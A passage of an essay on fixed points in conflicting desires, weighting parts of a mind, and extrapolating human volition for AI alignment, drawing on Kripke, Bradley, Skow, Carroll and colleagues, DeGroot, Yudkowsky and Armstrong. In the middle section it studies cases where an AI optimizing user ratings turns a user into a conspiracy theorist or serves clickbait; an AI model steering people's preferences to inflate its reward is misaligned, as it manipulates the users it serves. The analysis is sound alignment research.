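Kripke started with no truth value for any sentence about truth and filled in a value only when the values already in place required it. The same method works for desires. Suppose a woman has five parts. Part A wants to go for a walk, regardless of what the other parts want. B wants whatever A wants, and C wants the opposite of what B wants. D wants whatever E wants, and E wants the opposite of what D wants.

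| Round | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | Walk | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | Walk | Walk | – | – | – |
| 3 | Walk | Walk | No walk | – | – |
| 4 | Walk | Walk | No walk | – | – |

Round 4 changes nothing, so the table has reached a fixed point. The process always reaches one, because if a rule gives an answer while some entries are blank, it gives the same answer after more of them are filled. Later rounds can fill blanks but never change an earlier entry, and with five parts there are only five blanks to fill. Kripke's language had infinitely many sentences, so it could take infinitely many rounds, but it reaches a fixed point for the same reason.

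This method does well on all three questions about convergence, since a fixed point exists, the process reaches it, and starting with every entry blank always leads to the same one. Other fixed points may exist. If D and E were both imitators, their entries would stay blank, but someone could consistently write "walk" for both or "no walk" for both. If D were an imitator and E a rebel, nobody could consistently fill in either entry. Kripke drew the same distinction between the liar sentence and "This sentence is true", which can consistently be either true or false.

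The drawback is that the AI gets no answer where it most needs one. The man's desire for the banana is left blank, but he will still either have a banana or not. The blank doesn't mean that he is indifferent, because then he would be content with either result, or that there is a 50% chance he wants the banana.

The AI could adopt a default, such as withholding the banana whenever the table leaves the man's desire blank. But then he wants the banana because he doesn't have it. If the AI enters that desire in the table and gives him the banana, he no longer wants it. Kripke's argument doesn't cover this procedure, because filling a blank can now reverse an earlier entry. The AI can keep its fixed point only by ignoring his reaction to the default, even though the procedure is meant to find out what he wants.

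### A desire for its own frustration

The banana equation also describes a man whose only desire is that this very desire be frustrated. That desire is satisfied if and only if it is frustrated. Philosophers have discussed such desires mainly because of a popular theory of welfare, which holds that a person's life goes better when they get what they want and worse when they don't, in proportion to how strongly they want it.

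Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, imagines a man called Epimenides who has only two desires. One, of strength 5, is for an apple, which he doesn't get. The other, of strength 10, is that his life go badly. If this second desire is satisfied, his welfare is 10 − 5 = 5, so his life goes well and the desire is not satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −10 − 5 = −15, so his life goes badly and the desire is satisfied.

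Heathwood (2005), in *The problem of defective desires*, had already defended the theory by arguing that a man could want his frustrated desires to outweigh his satisfied ones, and that this desire can lead to the same contradiction without any theory of welfare. Everyone therefore faces the problem, and any solution for desires in general will also work for the theory. One solution may be that nobody can really have such a desire.

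Bradley replies that this solution still has a drawback for the theory. Wanting one's life to go badly seems perfectly possible, and it becomes paradoxical only if welfare consists of satisfied desires. Someone who has done terrible things might want this out of a sense of justice.

Bradley also rejects several ways of excluding the troublesome desires. He objects to counting only first-order desires towards welfare because the theory should count it as a gain when a smoker loses a craving she wanted to be rid of. Excluding desires about one's whole life doesn't solve the problem either, because it can arise without them. Bradley imagines a man who lives for two days and has one desire on each. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. Neither desire is about his whole life, but Tuesday goes well only if it doesn't go well. The man's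 Tuesday self is a rebel and his Wednesday self is an imitator, so successive selves can have the same problem as parts of a divided mind.

*Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) takes more seriously the idea that such desires are impossible. On one account, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. A desire for its own frustration doesn't consistently divide possible worlds into those the person wants and those he doesn't, so no behaviour could amount to having it. A person may therefore be wrong when he says, and even believes, that he has this desire.

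But Skow finds this answer strained for the desire to be badly off. Suppose a man wants to be badly off with strength 10 and is eating peanuts, which he wants with strength 20. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, and there is no contradiction. His appetite weakens as he eats, and the contradiction appears once it falls below 10. If contradictory desires are impossible, he must stop wanting to be badly off at that moment, although he would insist that only his appetite had changed.

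Skow's own solution is that desires can be satisfied to a degree. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes 3:01 has nearly got what he wanted. Suppose that Epimenides' welfare W can range from −15 to 15, and that the degree to which he gets his wish to be badly off falls steadily from 1 at the bottom of that range to −1 at the top. The degree is then −W/15, so

W = −5 + 10 × (−W/15),

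which gives W = −3. His life goes slightly badly, and his wish is satisfied to degree 0.2. The steady fall is only the simplest assumption, and any continuous change would also give a solution, for the same reason that a smooth f(g) must meet g.

This suggests another way to help the man with the banana. If the amount he wanted fell smoothly as the amount he had rose, he might be content with half a banana, with no coin toss to resolve afterwards. Skow suspects that a desire can be satisfied to a degree only when its object comes in degrees, as a banana does but a vote or a marriage doesn't.

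Skow's solution also rules out some desires, such as a desire to be badly off that is fully satisfied at any welfare below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise. Skow doubts that people can tell by introspection whether their desires have such sharp cutoffs. He may be right, but some desires could still have them. He also doesn't offer a complete answer for the opposite case, a person whose only desire is to be well off. Either answer is consistent for this person, as it is for the man who wants whatever he gets, and Skow thinks there may be no fact about how well off they are.

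Jerzak denies that the paradox shows any of these desires to be impossible. Suppose Ben's strongest desire is for his friend Monika to get a job, and Mal wants Ben not to get what he wants. Ben then forgets about Monika and starts wanting Mal to get what she wants. If these two desires can't exist together, either Mal has lost hers although nothing else about her has changed, or something has stopped Ben from forming an ordinary, kind wish. Jerzak finds both unbelievable.

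Jerzak concludes that it is indeterminate who gets what they want, as in Kripke's approach. This means giving up the rule of classical logic that an assumption must be false if it leads to a contradiction. Bradley had doubted that solutions to the liar paradox would carry over, because the liar sentence is obviously defective in some way, while the thought that one's life is going badly is not. Jerzak takes the lack of any defect in the desires as a reason to change the logic instead, and he counts it as an advantage that the same change deals with the liar.

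Where it applies, Skow's kind of answer is more useful to an AI that has to act, because it gives the AI a degree of satisfaction to base its choice on rather than a gap. But the AI would have to know that the person's desires vary continuously. Otherwise, Jerzak's answer would be more honest.

### An AI that changes the desires it consults

The man's reaction to the banana is a small instance of a problem that Yudkowsky left open in 2004. He wanted CEV to check whether anything done now would threaten what people will later value. But the AI would be one of the main forces shaping the future, so it would have to predict what people will value partly from its own actions, which in turn depend on that prediction. Yudkowsky called this the "order-of-evaluation problem" and said he was still working on how to keep it from becoming an infinite recursion.

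An AI might stop the recursion by looking for a fixed point, an action that people would still want after it had changed them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples of how this can go wrong.

Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike the life. Like the man with the banana, he therefore wants to be a poet only while he isn't one, so his desires have no fixed point.

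Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If his AI showed them to him, he would become a conspiracy theorist and want to see more. Like the man who wants whatever he gets, Bob has two fixed points, and the AI's action determines which one he reaches. He would be happy with either result, so his happiness is not evidence that the AI chose well.

Carroll and colleagues build a general model of such cases. They start from a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent acting over time. It consists of the possible states of the world, the available actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. They add the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function, and the AI's actions can change θ as well as the world. The AI's score over a series of steps is then

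R_θ(step 1) + R_θ(step 2) + … + R_θ(last step),

and somebody has to specify which θ rates each step. If no single policy is best according to every θ the person could reach, Carroll and colleagues call the case normatively ambiguous. Bob's case is, because one Bob would never want to see conspiracy theories and the other would always want to.

They compare eight ways of specifying whose ratings count.

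| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | The AI gains by making him easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | He can't change his mind, or his later self may be miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person he would have been at each step without the AI | The AI can't help him improve on that, and may still influence him badly |
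| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, if the AI leaves the course of his desires unchanged | The AI can often do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The AI is less capable and may still influence him badly |
| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person | Somebody has to choose the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version he could become, none of whom may do worse than if the AI did nothing | The AI can often do nothing at all |

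Under real-time reward, the AI converts Bob. He still dislikes conspiracy theories when he sees the first one, so he rates it −100, but he rates each later one 100. Over three steps, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and every further step adds another 100. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for people with two possible cognitive states and a one-way switch between them. If the switch leads to higher average ratings in the long run than any policy that avoids it, an AI that plans far enough ahead will cause the switch.

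Planning only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent an AI from being a bad influence. Clickbait gets a good rating immediately but damages the user's trust later, so an AI that plans one step ahead chooses it when one that planned further wouldn't.

An AI that optimizes initial reward protects Bob if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist and later loses interest, the AI draws him back to them. The AI also makes Derek a poet and keeps him one, though he now rates every step at −10.

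Under ParetoUD, the AI may influence someone only if every version of him that he could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. For Bob, only doing nothing passes this test. The AI would also withhold the banana, because the man would object if he had it, though he would complain without it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their toy examples prove that each notion can fail but don't show how often it would. The notions fail even though the AI in these examples knows exactly how each person would change and what each version of him would want, so having a full description of someone's mind wouldn't remove the difficulty.

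We can't tell from the numbers alone whether the AI's influence on Bob is desirable. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable. For example, the AI might persuade a boy who hates practising the piano to keep at it until he loves it. The two cases must differ in something other than how much the earlier and later selves like the result, such as whether the AI misled the person.

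CEV has been listed as a kind of privileged reward. This fits if the AI works out a person's volition once, before it acts, and then holds it fixed. Doing so would also end the recursion, but somebody would still have to define the privileged version, which is the problem that Fred's hatred and Huck's sympathy raised. But Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to respond to future regret ("if we predictably scream later, the rules change now"), and the man who wants the banana only when it is withheld will predictably regret either rule.

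The analysis leaves out two things that matter to extrapolation. It covers only cognitive states that a person could reach, and a fully informed self may not be one of them. It also gives people no direct way to rate changes in their own desires. Derek can rate being a poet, but he can't say he minds becoming someone who hates poetry. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge both limits, and suggest that adding these preferences about one's own desires, or meta-preferences, could help show which influences are legitimate.

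### Steering how desires change

If an AI can't avoid changing what people want, it might aim to change it well. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) proposes treating alignment as a problem of controlling how preferences develop, rather than satisfying the preferences people have now. In its model, the AI's actions and interface design affect both the world and how the person evaluates it. The person has short-term wants, practical goals, an identity and abstract values, all of which can change and can conflict.

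They support this with a large body of psychological research. After making a choice, for example, people often come to value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if their initial preferences were weak. Most people are therefore a little like the man who wants whatever he gets. Asking people what they want can also change the answer. They favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. An AI that asked the man whether he wanted a banana might create part of the desire it was trying to discover.

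Kanwal and Tran want preferences to develop coherently, from good information and without manipulation, in ways that people endorse on reflection and that leave them better able to act. These standards would rule out what the AI did to Bob if it misled him. They are also more ambitious than Carroll and colleagues' safest option, which often amounts to doing nothing.

But they don't always select one outcome. An AI could resolve the man's conflicting desires by honestly helping him either to enjoy bananas or to stop caring about them. Either way, his desires would be coherent, and he would probably endorse them and be glad of the help. His original desires give the AI no reason to prefer one change to the other. It could ask him which he would prefer, but that wouldn't help if he would want whichever one he didn't get.

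## Parts that decide how much each part counts

Unlike the man with the banana, other people can tell an AI something useful about which desires they would rather have. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew 2018) describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time. Giang has a meta-preference about how much his serious side should count. He wants to keep his preference for seriousness, but he would like to care about it slightly less and about frivolity slightly more, as his friend Gail does.

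Such meta-preferences might supply the weights that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open, but the parts of a mind can disagree about weights too. *Multiplicity, Self-Narrative, and Akrasia* (2014) describes a person with a "work self", who thinks career should come before family, and a "family self", who thinks the opposite. Suppose an AI asks each self how much weight the two of them should get. To combine their answers, it would already need to know how much weight to give each self.

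A model of how groups reach agreement offers a way out of this circle. In DeGroot's (1974) model, people repeatedly replace their own opinion with a weighted average of everybody's. Keith Lehrer and Carl Wagner developed the idea in their 1981 book *Rational Consensus in Science and Society*. Lehrer (1997) suggested that people have a system for evaluating their own mental states that can resolve conflicts within a person as well as between people. The model was made for groups, so its use here for the parts of one mind is an illustration, and the numbers are invented.

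### Averaging views about weights

Suppose the woman's two selves hold these views.

| | Weight for the work self | Weight for the family self |
|---|---|---|
| Work self's view | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Family self's view | 0.3 | 0.7 |

If she starts by counting both selves equally, averaging their views gives the work self a weight of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. But if the work self counts for more, so should its view about the weights. Averaging again with the new weights gives it 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66, and the next two rounds give it 0.696 and about 0.718.

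In general, each round changes the work self's weight from w to

0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w.

The fixed point for the work self's weight is 0.75, because 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.75. Each round cuts the distance to that point by 40%, so the two weights approach 0.75 and 0.25 whatever weights she starts with. Even if she gives the work self no weight at first, its weight rises to 0.3, then 0.48, then 0.588.

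The selves could also do the averaging themselves, which is closer to what Lehrer and Wagner had in mind. The work self gives the family self's opinion a weight of 0.1, so it revises its own weight to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. The family self gives the work self's opinion a weight of 0.3, so it raises the work self's weight to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48. After another round the two figures are 0.804 and 0.588, and with further rounds both approach 0.75.

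*Resolving Disagreement Through Mutual Respect* (Martini, Sprenger and Colyvan, 2012) distinguishes this kind of consensus from a compromise, in which people accept a decision but privately keep their original views. The man who divided ten hours between work and rest reached a compromise, since each part still wanted all ten. If the woman's selves reach a consensus, they agree on the weights, so further averaging changes nothing.

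The weights can then determine how many evening hours she works each week. If the work self wants 16 and the family self wants 1, she works 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 1 = 12.25 hours. This calculation is easy because both preferences are in hours. Weighting the selves' utilities instead would require first putting those utilities on a common scale.

### When the weights don't settle

Let a be the weight that the work self gives the family self, and b the weight that the family self gives the work self. The fixed point for the work self's weight is b/(a + b), and each round multiplies the distance from it by 1 − a − b. In the example, a is 0.1 and b is 0.3, so the multiplier is 0.6.

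If each self backs only itself, a and b are both 0. Averaging then leaves any weights unchanged, so every weighting is an equilibrium and the woman keeps the one she started with.

If each self backs only the other, a and b are both 1 and the multiplier is −1. Equal weights are an equilibrium, but if she starts by giving the work self a weight of 0.8, that weight alternates between 0.8 and 0.2 forever. The same thing can happen with more parts. *The DeGroot Learning Model* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives an example of a group in which one member listens equally to two others, who both listen only to that member, and their opinions alternate forever.

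The Perron-Frobenius theorem, a result about tables of numbers that are never negative, gives a condition that rules out both failures. It has two halves:

- Starting from any part, it must be possible to reach every other part through a chain in which each part gives some weight to the next. Selves that back only themselves fail this test.
- The lengths of all the loops, meaning chains that return to where they began, must have no common factor greater than 1. Selves that back only each other fail this test, because every loop has an even length.

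Parts that meet the first requirement also meet the second if at least one of them gives itself some weight, because that is a loop of length 1. There is then exactly one set of final weights, which gives every part some weight, and repeated averaging approaches it from any starting weights.

Wolitzky explains why the parts must end up agreeing. As long as the family self gives the work self less weight than the work self gives itself, averaging in the work self's higher figure will raise the family self's own figure. Their views therefore can't settle until the two figures match.

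### Selves that barely listen to each other

The condition requires some weight between the parts but doesn't specify how much. Suppose the work self gives the family self a weight of c, and the family self gives the work self a weight of 3c. The fixed point is 3c/(c + 3c) = 0.75 for any positive c, however small, but at c = 0 there is no single limit.

| c | Work self's weight after 10 rounds, starting at 0.5 | After 100 rounds | Limit | Rounds to halve the gap |
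|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 17 |
| 0.001 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 173 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Wherever she starts | Never |

For the first ten rounds, a woman with c = 0.001 is hard to tell apart from a woman whose selves ignore each other completely, but only the first woman has a unique set of final weights.

In *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, Simon and Ando (1961) called systems like this nearly decomposable. They showed that such a system behaves like a set of independent subsystems plus one aggregate system with a single variable for each subsystem. Psych Safety's *The Architecture of Complexity*, a summary of a later essay by Simon, mentions his example of heat flowing between the rooms of an insulated building. Each room soon reaches an even temperature, but the rooms take much longer to match one another. *Formal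 Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems* describes later work that estimated the error of this approximation for tables whose rows add up to 1, like the table of the woman's views.

Suppose the work self consists of ambition and a fear of being fired, and the family self consists of love and guilt. Ambition and fear each split 99% of their support equally between themselves and 1% equally between love and guilt. Love and guilt each split 97% equally between themselves and 3% equally between ambition and fear. After one round, ambition and fear have equal weights, and so do love and guilt. The total weights of the work and family selves then move slowly towards 0.75 and 0.25, with the remaining distance halving every 17 rounds. An observer could reasonably report two settled selves after two or three rounds, but would report only one after two hundred.

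Minds may well be nearly decomposable. Simon (2002) argued that all multicelled organisms seem to have this structure because natural selection improves such organisms faster. But he was writing about rates of interaction between components, and it doesn't follow that an ambition and a love of family are components in that sense.

An AI could calculate the woman's limit immediately, but it is doubtful that a limit resting on very weak links should have authority over her life. If each round took a month of honest reflection, halving the gap at c = 0.001 would take more than 14 years. The calculation is also very sensitive to small errors when c is this low. At c = 0.001, the selves give each other 0.001 and 0.003. If the AI had misread both figures by 0.002, and they were really 0.003 and 0.001, the work self's correct weight would be 0.25 instead of 0.75. Errors of that size at c = 0.1 would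 only change its weight from 0.75 to 0.745.

It probably matters why the links are weak. The selves may rarely meet, because the woman never thinks about her family at work or about work at home, but make real concessions when they do. Extrapolation could then bring them together more often. If this raised both cross-weights in proportion, the averaging would go faster but reach the same limit, and 0.75 would be a fair account of what she thinks. But the selves may instead know each other's case perfectly well and concede almost nothing. The limit then turns two tiny concessions into a single answer, and it seems more honest to say that she has two volitions and needs a bargain between them.

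The links could also depend on how far apart the parts are. Wolitzky describes a variant in which people average only with those whose opinions are close to their own. Suppose three parts of a man want him to spend 2, 6 and 10 hours a week alone, and each ignores any figure 5 or more hours from its own. After one round they want 4, 6 and 8, and after two they all want 6. Without the middle part, the other two would never move. So whether he has one volition or two can depend on whether he has a part with a view between the others.

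### Weights from habits

A self-described toy model, posted on an internet forum in 2026, bases the weights on what a person repeatedly does rather than on what the parts think of one another. Its example is Bob, a Calvinist who gets up at 4 a.m., works until 7 p.m., eats a plain dinner, prays and goes to bed at 8. One night a thunderstorm keeps him awake, and he spends the next day watching television. The day after, he returns to his routine. The model treats Bob on a good day and Bob on a bad day as subagents that compete to appear more often.

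One proposal lists the possible states of Bob and his surroundings, with the probability of moving from each state to each of the others. It divides Bob's behavior into patterns that keep their shape over time. By the Perron-Frobenius theorem, one pattern lasts and the others normally fade. The author compares this to natural selection and suggests that the surviving pattern gives Bob a single coherent set of values.

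Suppose Bob's days follow the same numbers as the woman's two selves, so that he has a good day with probability 0.9 after a good day and 0.3 after a bad one. In the long run, three quarters of his days are good, so the pattern that lasts is a mixture of good and bad days rather than the good routine. The pattern that fades is the difference between them, with +1 for a good day and −1 for a bad one. A share of days can't be negative, so this pattern isn't a routine Bob could follow. Neither pattern is Bob on a good day or Bob on a bad day, so the mathematics doesn't pick out the subagents in the story. The author also concedes that the step from patterns to values may be a stretch.

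Even a repaired version would measure how often Bob does something, and Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes his drug every day despite wanting not to. Other models of competing parts have the same limitation. In *Complex Behavior from Simple (Sub)Agents*, a powerful new goal draws attention away from three older goals the agent had been tending well. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* describes AI systems in which training strengthens whatever patterns lead to rewarded actions. These models may predict behavior better than the averaging model does, but a part's success in gaining control doesn't justify the weight it gets.

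### Why average, and why keep averaging

The averaging model needs parts with opinions about each other. Something like this happens in everyday life. In *Self-Trust and Self-Confidence*, a woman leaving for a long vacation remembers locking her door but drives back to check, because the part of her that wants to be certain doubts what her practical side has done. But such a doubt is much less precise than a numerical weight like 0.3, and a part such as a phone habit presumably has no opinion about how much anxiety should count.

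Even if the parts have such opinions, they still need a reason to average them in this way. Martini and colleagues point out that a geometric average, which multiplies opinions instead of adding them, has attractive mathematical properties too. With weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the geometric average of 16 hours and 1 hour is 16^0.75 × 1^0.25 = 8 hours, so the woman would have more than four extra hours a week with her family.

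They conclude that when people disagree about facts, nothing in the model justifies choosing ordinary averages. When people disagree about preferences, a weight can stand for how much one person wants to agree with another, and they think ordinary averaging then follows naturally. This defense is reasonable for friends choosing a restaurant, but it assumes that the parties want a consensus, and the woman's work self might be happy to get its way without one.

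Repeating the average is just as hard to justify. If she started with equal weights and stopped after one round, the work self would get 0.6 instead of 0.75. By then each self has already taken the other's opinion into account, and further rounds may count the same opinion several times. One remedy is for the selves to listen less each time. Suppose each round closes half as large a share of the remaining gap as the round before. The work self's weight then settles at about 0.65 if it started at 0.5, and at anything from 0.46 to 0.85 if it started elsewhere. Avoiding the double counting this way makes the result depend on the starting weights again, so the model no longer gives a unique answer.

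Martini and colleagues reply that repetition can reveal something new about preferences. If a friend still wants Thai food after several rounds, you may learn that she cares about it more than you do, and be glad to give way. But she may be holding out because she doesn't care what you want. They think you can't tell these cases apart in practice, and should accommodate her either way. An AI that could read her motives might be able to. That would matter for Eric, whose protector, out of an old fear, insists on pleasing everyone.

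### Letting a part vote on itself

In this model, a self can increase its final share by being stubborn. If the work self raised the weight it gives itself from 0.9 to 0.95, its final share would rise from 0.75 to 0.3/(0.05 + 0.3), or about 0.86. If the family self then raised its own weight to 0.95, each would get half. Each self gains by conceding less, whatever the other concedes, until neither concedes anything and the model no longer gives a single answer. An AI that read the selves' views directly could stop them from lying about how much they concede, but a sincerely stubborn self would still get a larger share.

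Success may also make a part more stubborn. *Opinion Dynamics and the Evolution of Social Power in Influence Networks*, by Jia, Mirtabatabaei and colleagues, models groups that discuss one issue after another. Members who had more control over earlier decisions give their own opinions more weight in later ones, and power tends to concentrate in the most influential members.

Suppose a man's mind has three parts: ambition, friendship and music. Ambition divides the weight it gives away equally between the other two. Friendship and music each give two thirds of what they give away to ambition, and a third to each other. If all three are equally sure of themselves, ambition ends up with 40% of the weight and the others with 30% each. If each part's confidence then follows its power from one decision to the next, the shares move to 50%, 25% and 25%. Ambition's share grows because it has become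 surer of itself, although friendship and music think no better of it than before.

Banning parts from voting on themselves would remove stubborn parts' advantage, but a mind with only two parts would then alternate forever, because each part could back only the other. Three parts could still settle if each gave some weight to both of the others. The ban would also discard useful evidence, such as Giang's wish to be less serious. That wish is his serious side's vote on itself, and it seems to be among the best evidence of what he wants.

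### A part that wants another gone

The lowest weight one part can give another is zero. Fred's principle against hatred would presumably give zero to his hatred of Steve, and the hatred would give zero to the principle. Each part then gives all its weight to itself, so averaging changes nothing. The hatred keeps its starting weight, and the principle, which Yudkowsky thought decisive, has no effect on it.

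Huck's case is worse. His conscience gives itself a weight of 1 and sympathy for a runaway slave no weight at all. But his sympathy gives his conscience some weight, since Huck feels that he has done wrong even after he protects Jim. If that weight is 0.1, sympathy loses a tenth of its total weight in every round. If it starts with half the total, it has about 17% after ten rounds, and its share approaches zero. The weights therefore converge to a single limit, even though the parts fail the Perron-Frobenius condition. Only conscience counts in that limit, so Jim is sent back to slavery because Huck's sympathy gave weight to a part that gave it none.

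Negative weights would let a part express hostility, but they could keep the weights from settling into an equilibrium. Suppose a part that wants a man to suffer gives itself 1.2 and his wish to enjoy life −0.2, while that wish gives the hostile part 0.1 and itself 0.9. If they start with equal weights, the hostile part's weight rises over four rounds to 0.65, 0.815, 0.9965 and then about 1.2. By then his wish to enjoy life has a weight of about −0.2, so an AI adding up what he wants would count each of his pleasures as a loss.

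## An extrapolation rule that chooses its own successor

The woman's work self and family self could change how much each of them counted, but they couldn't change the averaging rule. CEV lets people change the rule as well. Yudkowsky's definition of it ends "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". The rule used to work out what people want is therefore also used to work out whether they want that rule.

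### A rule good enough to find a better one

The programmers would write an initial rule for extrapolating volitions. The AI would apply it to humankind to work out which extrapolation rule people would want it to use. If the answer was a different rule, the AI would switch to that one and could repeat the process. A rule is a fixed point of this process if applying it yields the same rule.

Yudkowsky compares an extrapolation rule that chooses its own successor to an AI that begins to improve its own code before it is superintelligent. The initial rule needn't be the best one, but somebody has to define it precisely enough to program. The programmers could adjust the rule for years, and it could make obvious improvements to itself before attempting a complete rewrite.

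He saw this capacity for correction as a great advantage over giving an AI a short list of moral principles, because people who write such lists rarely ask what happens if they chose the wrong principles.

An initial rule can also prevent its own correction. If it requires people who disagree to compromise, they must compromise even about whether to drop that requirement, which makes it almost impossible to remove. Yudkowsky therefore wanted the initial rule to avoid "one-way steps". For the same reason, he opposed starting with an AI that carried out each person's volition separately. That arrangement would include no way to redesign it, whereas starting with a collective procedure would still allow a later decision to leave individuals alone.

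Suppose a mind has three parts. Parts 1 and 2 want majority rule, while part 3 wants every change to need unanimous consent. If the mind starts with majority rule, the parts vote two to one to keep it. If it starts with unanimous consent, part 3 blocks the switch to majority rule. Each rule stays in place once the mind starts with it, even though the parts want the same things in both cases.

Yudkowsky admits that something like this could happen to CEV. Different satisfactory initial rules might lead to different "self-consistent attractors" (states that nearby starting points move towards), or they might all lead to much the same place. He suggests that CEV could survey the possible starting and final rules and predict what humane philosophers would think of them, in case one clearly stood out. If several remained, each the best by its own standard, he would accept any of them as long as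 people ended up somewhere nice to live. He expects the programmers' choices to have enormous effects in any case, but thinks that trivial events, such as a bird singing outside their window, might too.

This attitude is reasonable if all the results are nice, but a rule's approval of itself doesn't establish that they are. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. Such a judge could catch a disaster, but he saw that a judge with our present values might also block moral progress. An American from 1800 shown the year 2000 might veto it, and even most abolitionists of that time would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

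### What self-approval guarantees

Stuart Armstrong's 2015 post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* explains why self-approval is weak evidence. Someone who revises her moral views until they are consistent stops when she no longer wants to change anything. Her original values influence where she ends up, but the test for stopping doesn't refer to them. If the process goes wrong, she will probably end up with a morality that is stable but not nice. A nasty CEV would likewise be coherent and contain no desire for further extrapolation.

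Armstrong notes that some moral realists, who think moral facts exist independently of what anyone wants, might welcome this freedom from the original values, because a process that discovers moral truth should be able to leave mistaken values behind. He replies that these processes have many possible end states, not just one or a few.

He also expects errors to make a process stop too early. A computing error, a confused concept or a lapse of human attention can push it into a stable state, where it stays. His example is a person trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. Her task becomes much easier if she drops one of the two values, but she is then unlikely to recover it. She could also become so enamoured of an imagined future that she overwrites her objections to it.

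This weakens the safeguard in Yudkowsky's proposal. CEV changes course if extrapolated people would object, but people who have lost a value during extrapolation will not object to its absence.

Some invented numbers make the argument more precise. Suppose a woman's past decisions favored culture over freedom in a share x of the cases where they conflicted. Whenever she faces a new case, she recalls three of these decisions at random and follows the majority. All three favor culture with probability x³, and exactly two do with probability 3x²(1 − x). Culture therefore wins a share

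x³ + 3x²(1 − x) = 3x² − 2x³

of the new cases. If she treats this share as the weight she gives to culture, and bases the next round of decisions on it, each round replaces x by 3x² − 2x³.

This precedent rule has three equilibria: 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 she keeps both values, but any small departure grows by about half each round. The table compares the precedent rule with one that replaces x with 0.5x + 0.2, the average of her present weight and a fixed 0.4.

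| Round | Precedent rule, from 0.49 | Precedent rule, from 0.51 | Averaging rule, from 0.49 | Averaging rule, from 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.485 | 0.515 | 0.445 | 0.455 |
| 5 | 0.425 | 0.575 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.925 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 12 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Under the precedent rule, a woman who starts at 0.49 soon cares only about freedom, while one who starts at 0.51 soon cares only about culture, and each is content with her final view.

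Errors also have different effects under the two rules. If a mistake sets the weight on culture to 0, the precedent rule keeps it there, because she has no decision in favor of culture left to recall. Under the averaging rule, the weight recovers to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.35 over the next three rounds.

Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reduce errors during extrapolation, specify most of the right values beforehand, stay close to the starting point, or work out what nasty end states have in common and avoid them. One commenter proposed a rule that a person's morality should never become simpler as it becomes more consistent, and Armstrong had suggested something similar. Another commenter objected that a man who stopped applying different moral rules to different races would make his morality both simpler and more consistent. That change is plainly an improvement, so the rule would prevent some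 good changes along with the bad ones.

The procedure could also keep each value's weight at or above 0.1. The woman who started at 0.49 would then end at 0.1, and the one who started at 0.51 would end at 0.9. Neither value would disappear, though the result would still depend on the starting weight. The same rule would preserve a tenth of Fred's hatred, which he is right to want to lose, so someone would still have to decide which values deserve protection.

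### Rules with only one equilibrium

The averaging rule reaches 0.4 from any start because it is a contraction, meaning that it always reduces the distance between two starting points by at least a fixed proportion. If d(x, y) is the distance between x and y, a rule F is a contraction when there is a constant c below 1 such that

d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y)

for every x and y. For the averaging rule, c is 0.5. The contraction mapping theorem, which the mathematician Stefan Banach published in 1922, says that a contraction has exactly one fixed point and that repeated rounds approach it from any start. (The theorem requires a complete space, which has no gaps where a limit should be.)

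F can't have two fixed points, because it would have to leave both where they were and also bring them closer together. An example shows why the rounds approach a fixed point. If c is 0.5 and the first round moves a weight by 0.1, the next rounds can move it by at most 0.05, 0.025 and so on. The moves add up to at most 0.2, so the weight can't cycle or drift forever. It converges to a value that another round leaves unchanged.

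The constant c has to be below 1. The woman who alternated between 2 and 10 hours alone followed a rule that kept distances the same, so c was exactly 1. A rule can also shrink every distance and still never settle. Suppose two men want savings of $1 million and $3 million, and each round of reflection raises a target of x million to x + 1/x million. Their targets rise to 2 and 3.33, then to 2.5 and 3.63. The gap shrinks each round, but both targets keep rising without limit, because the proportion by which the gap shrinks approaches zero.

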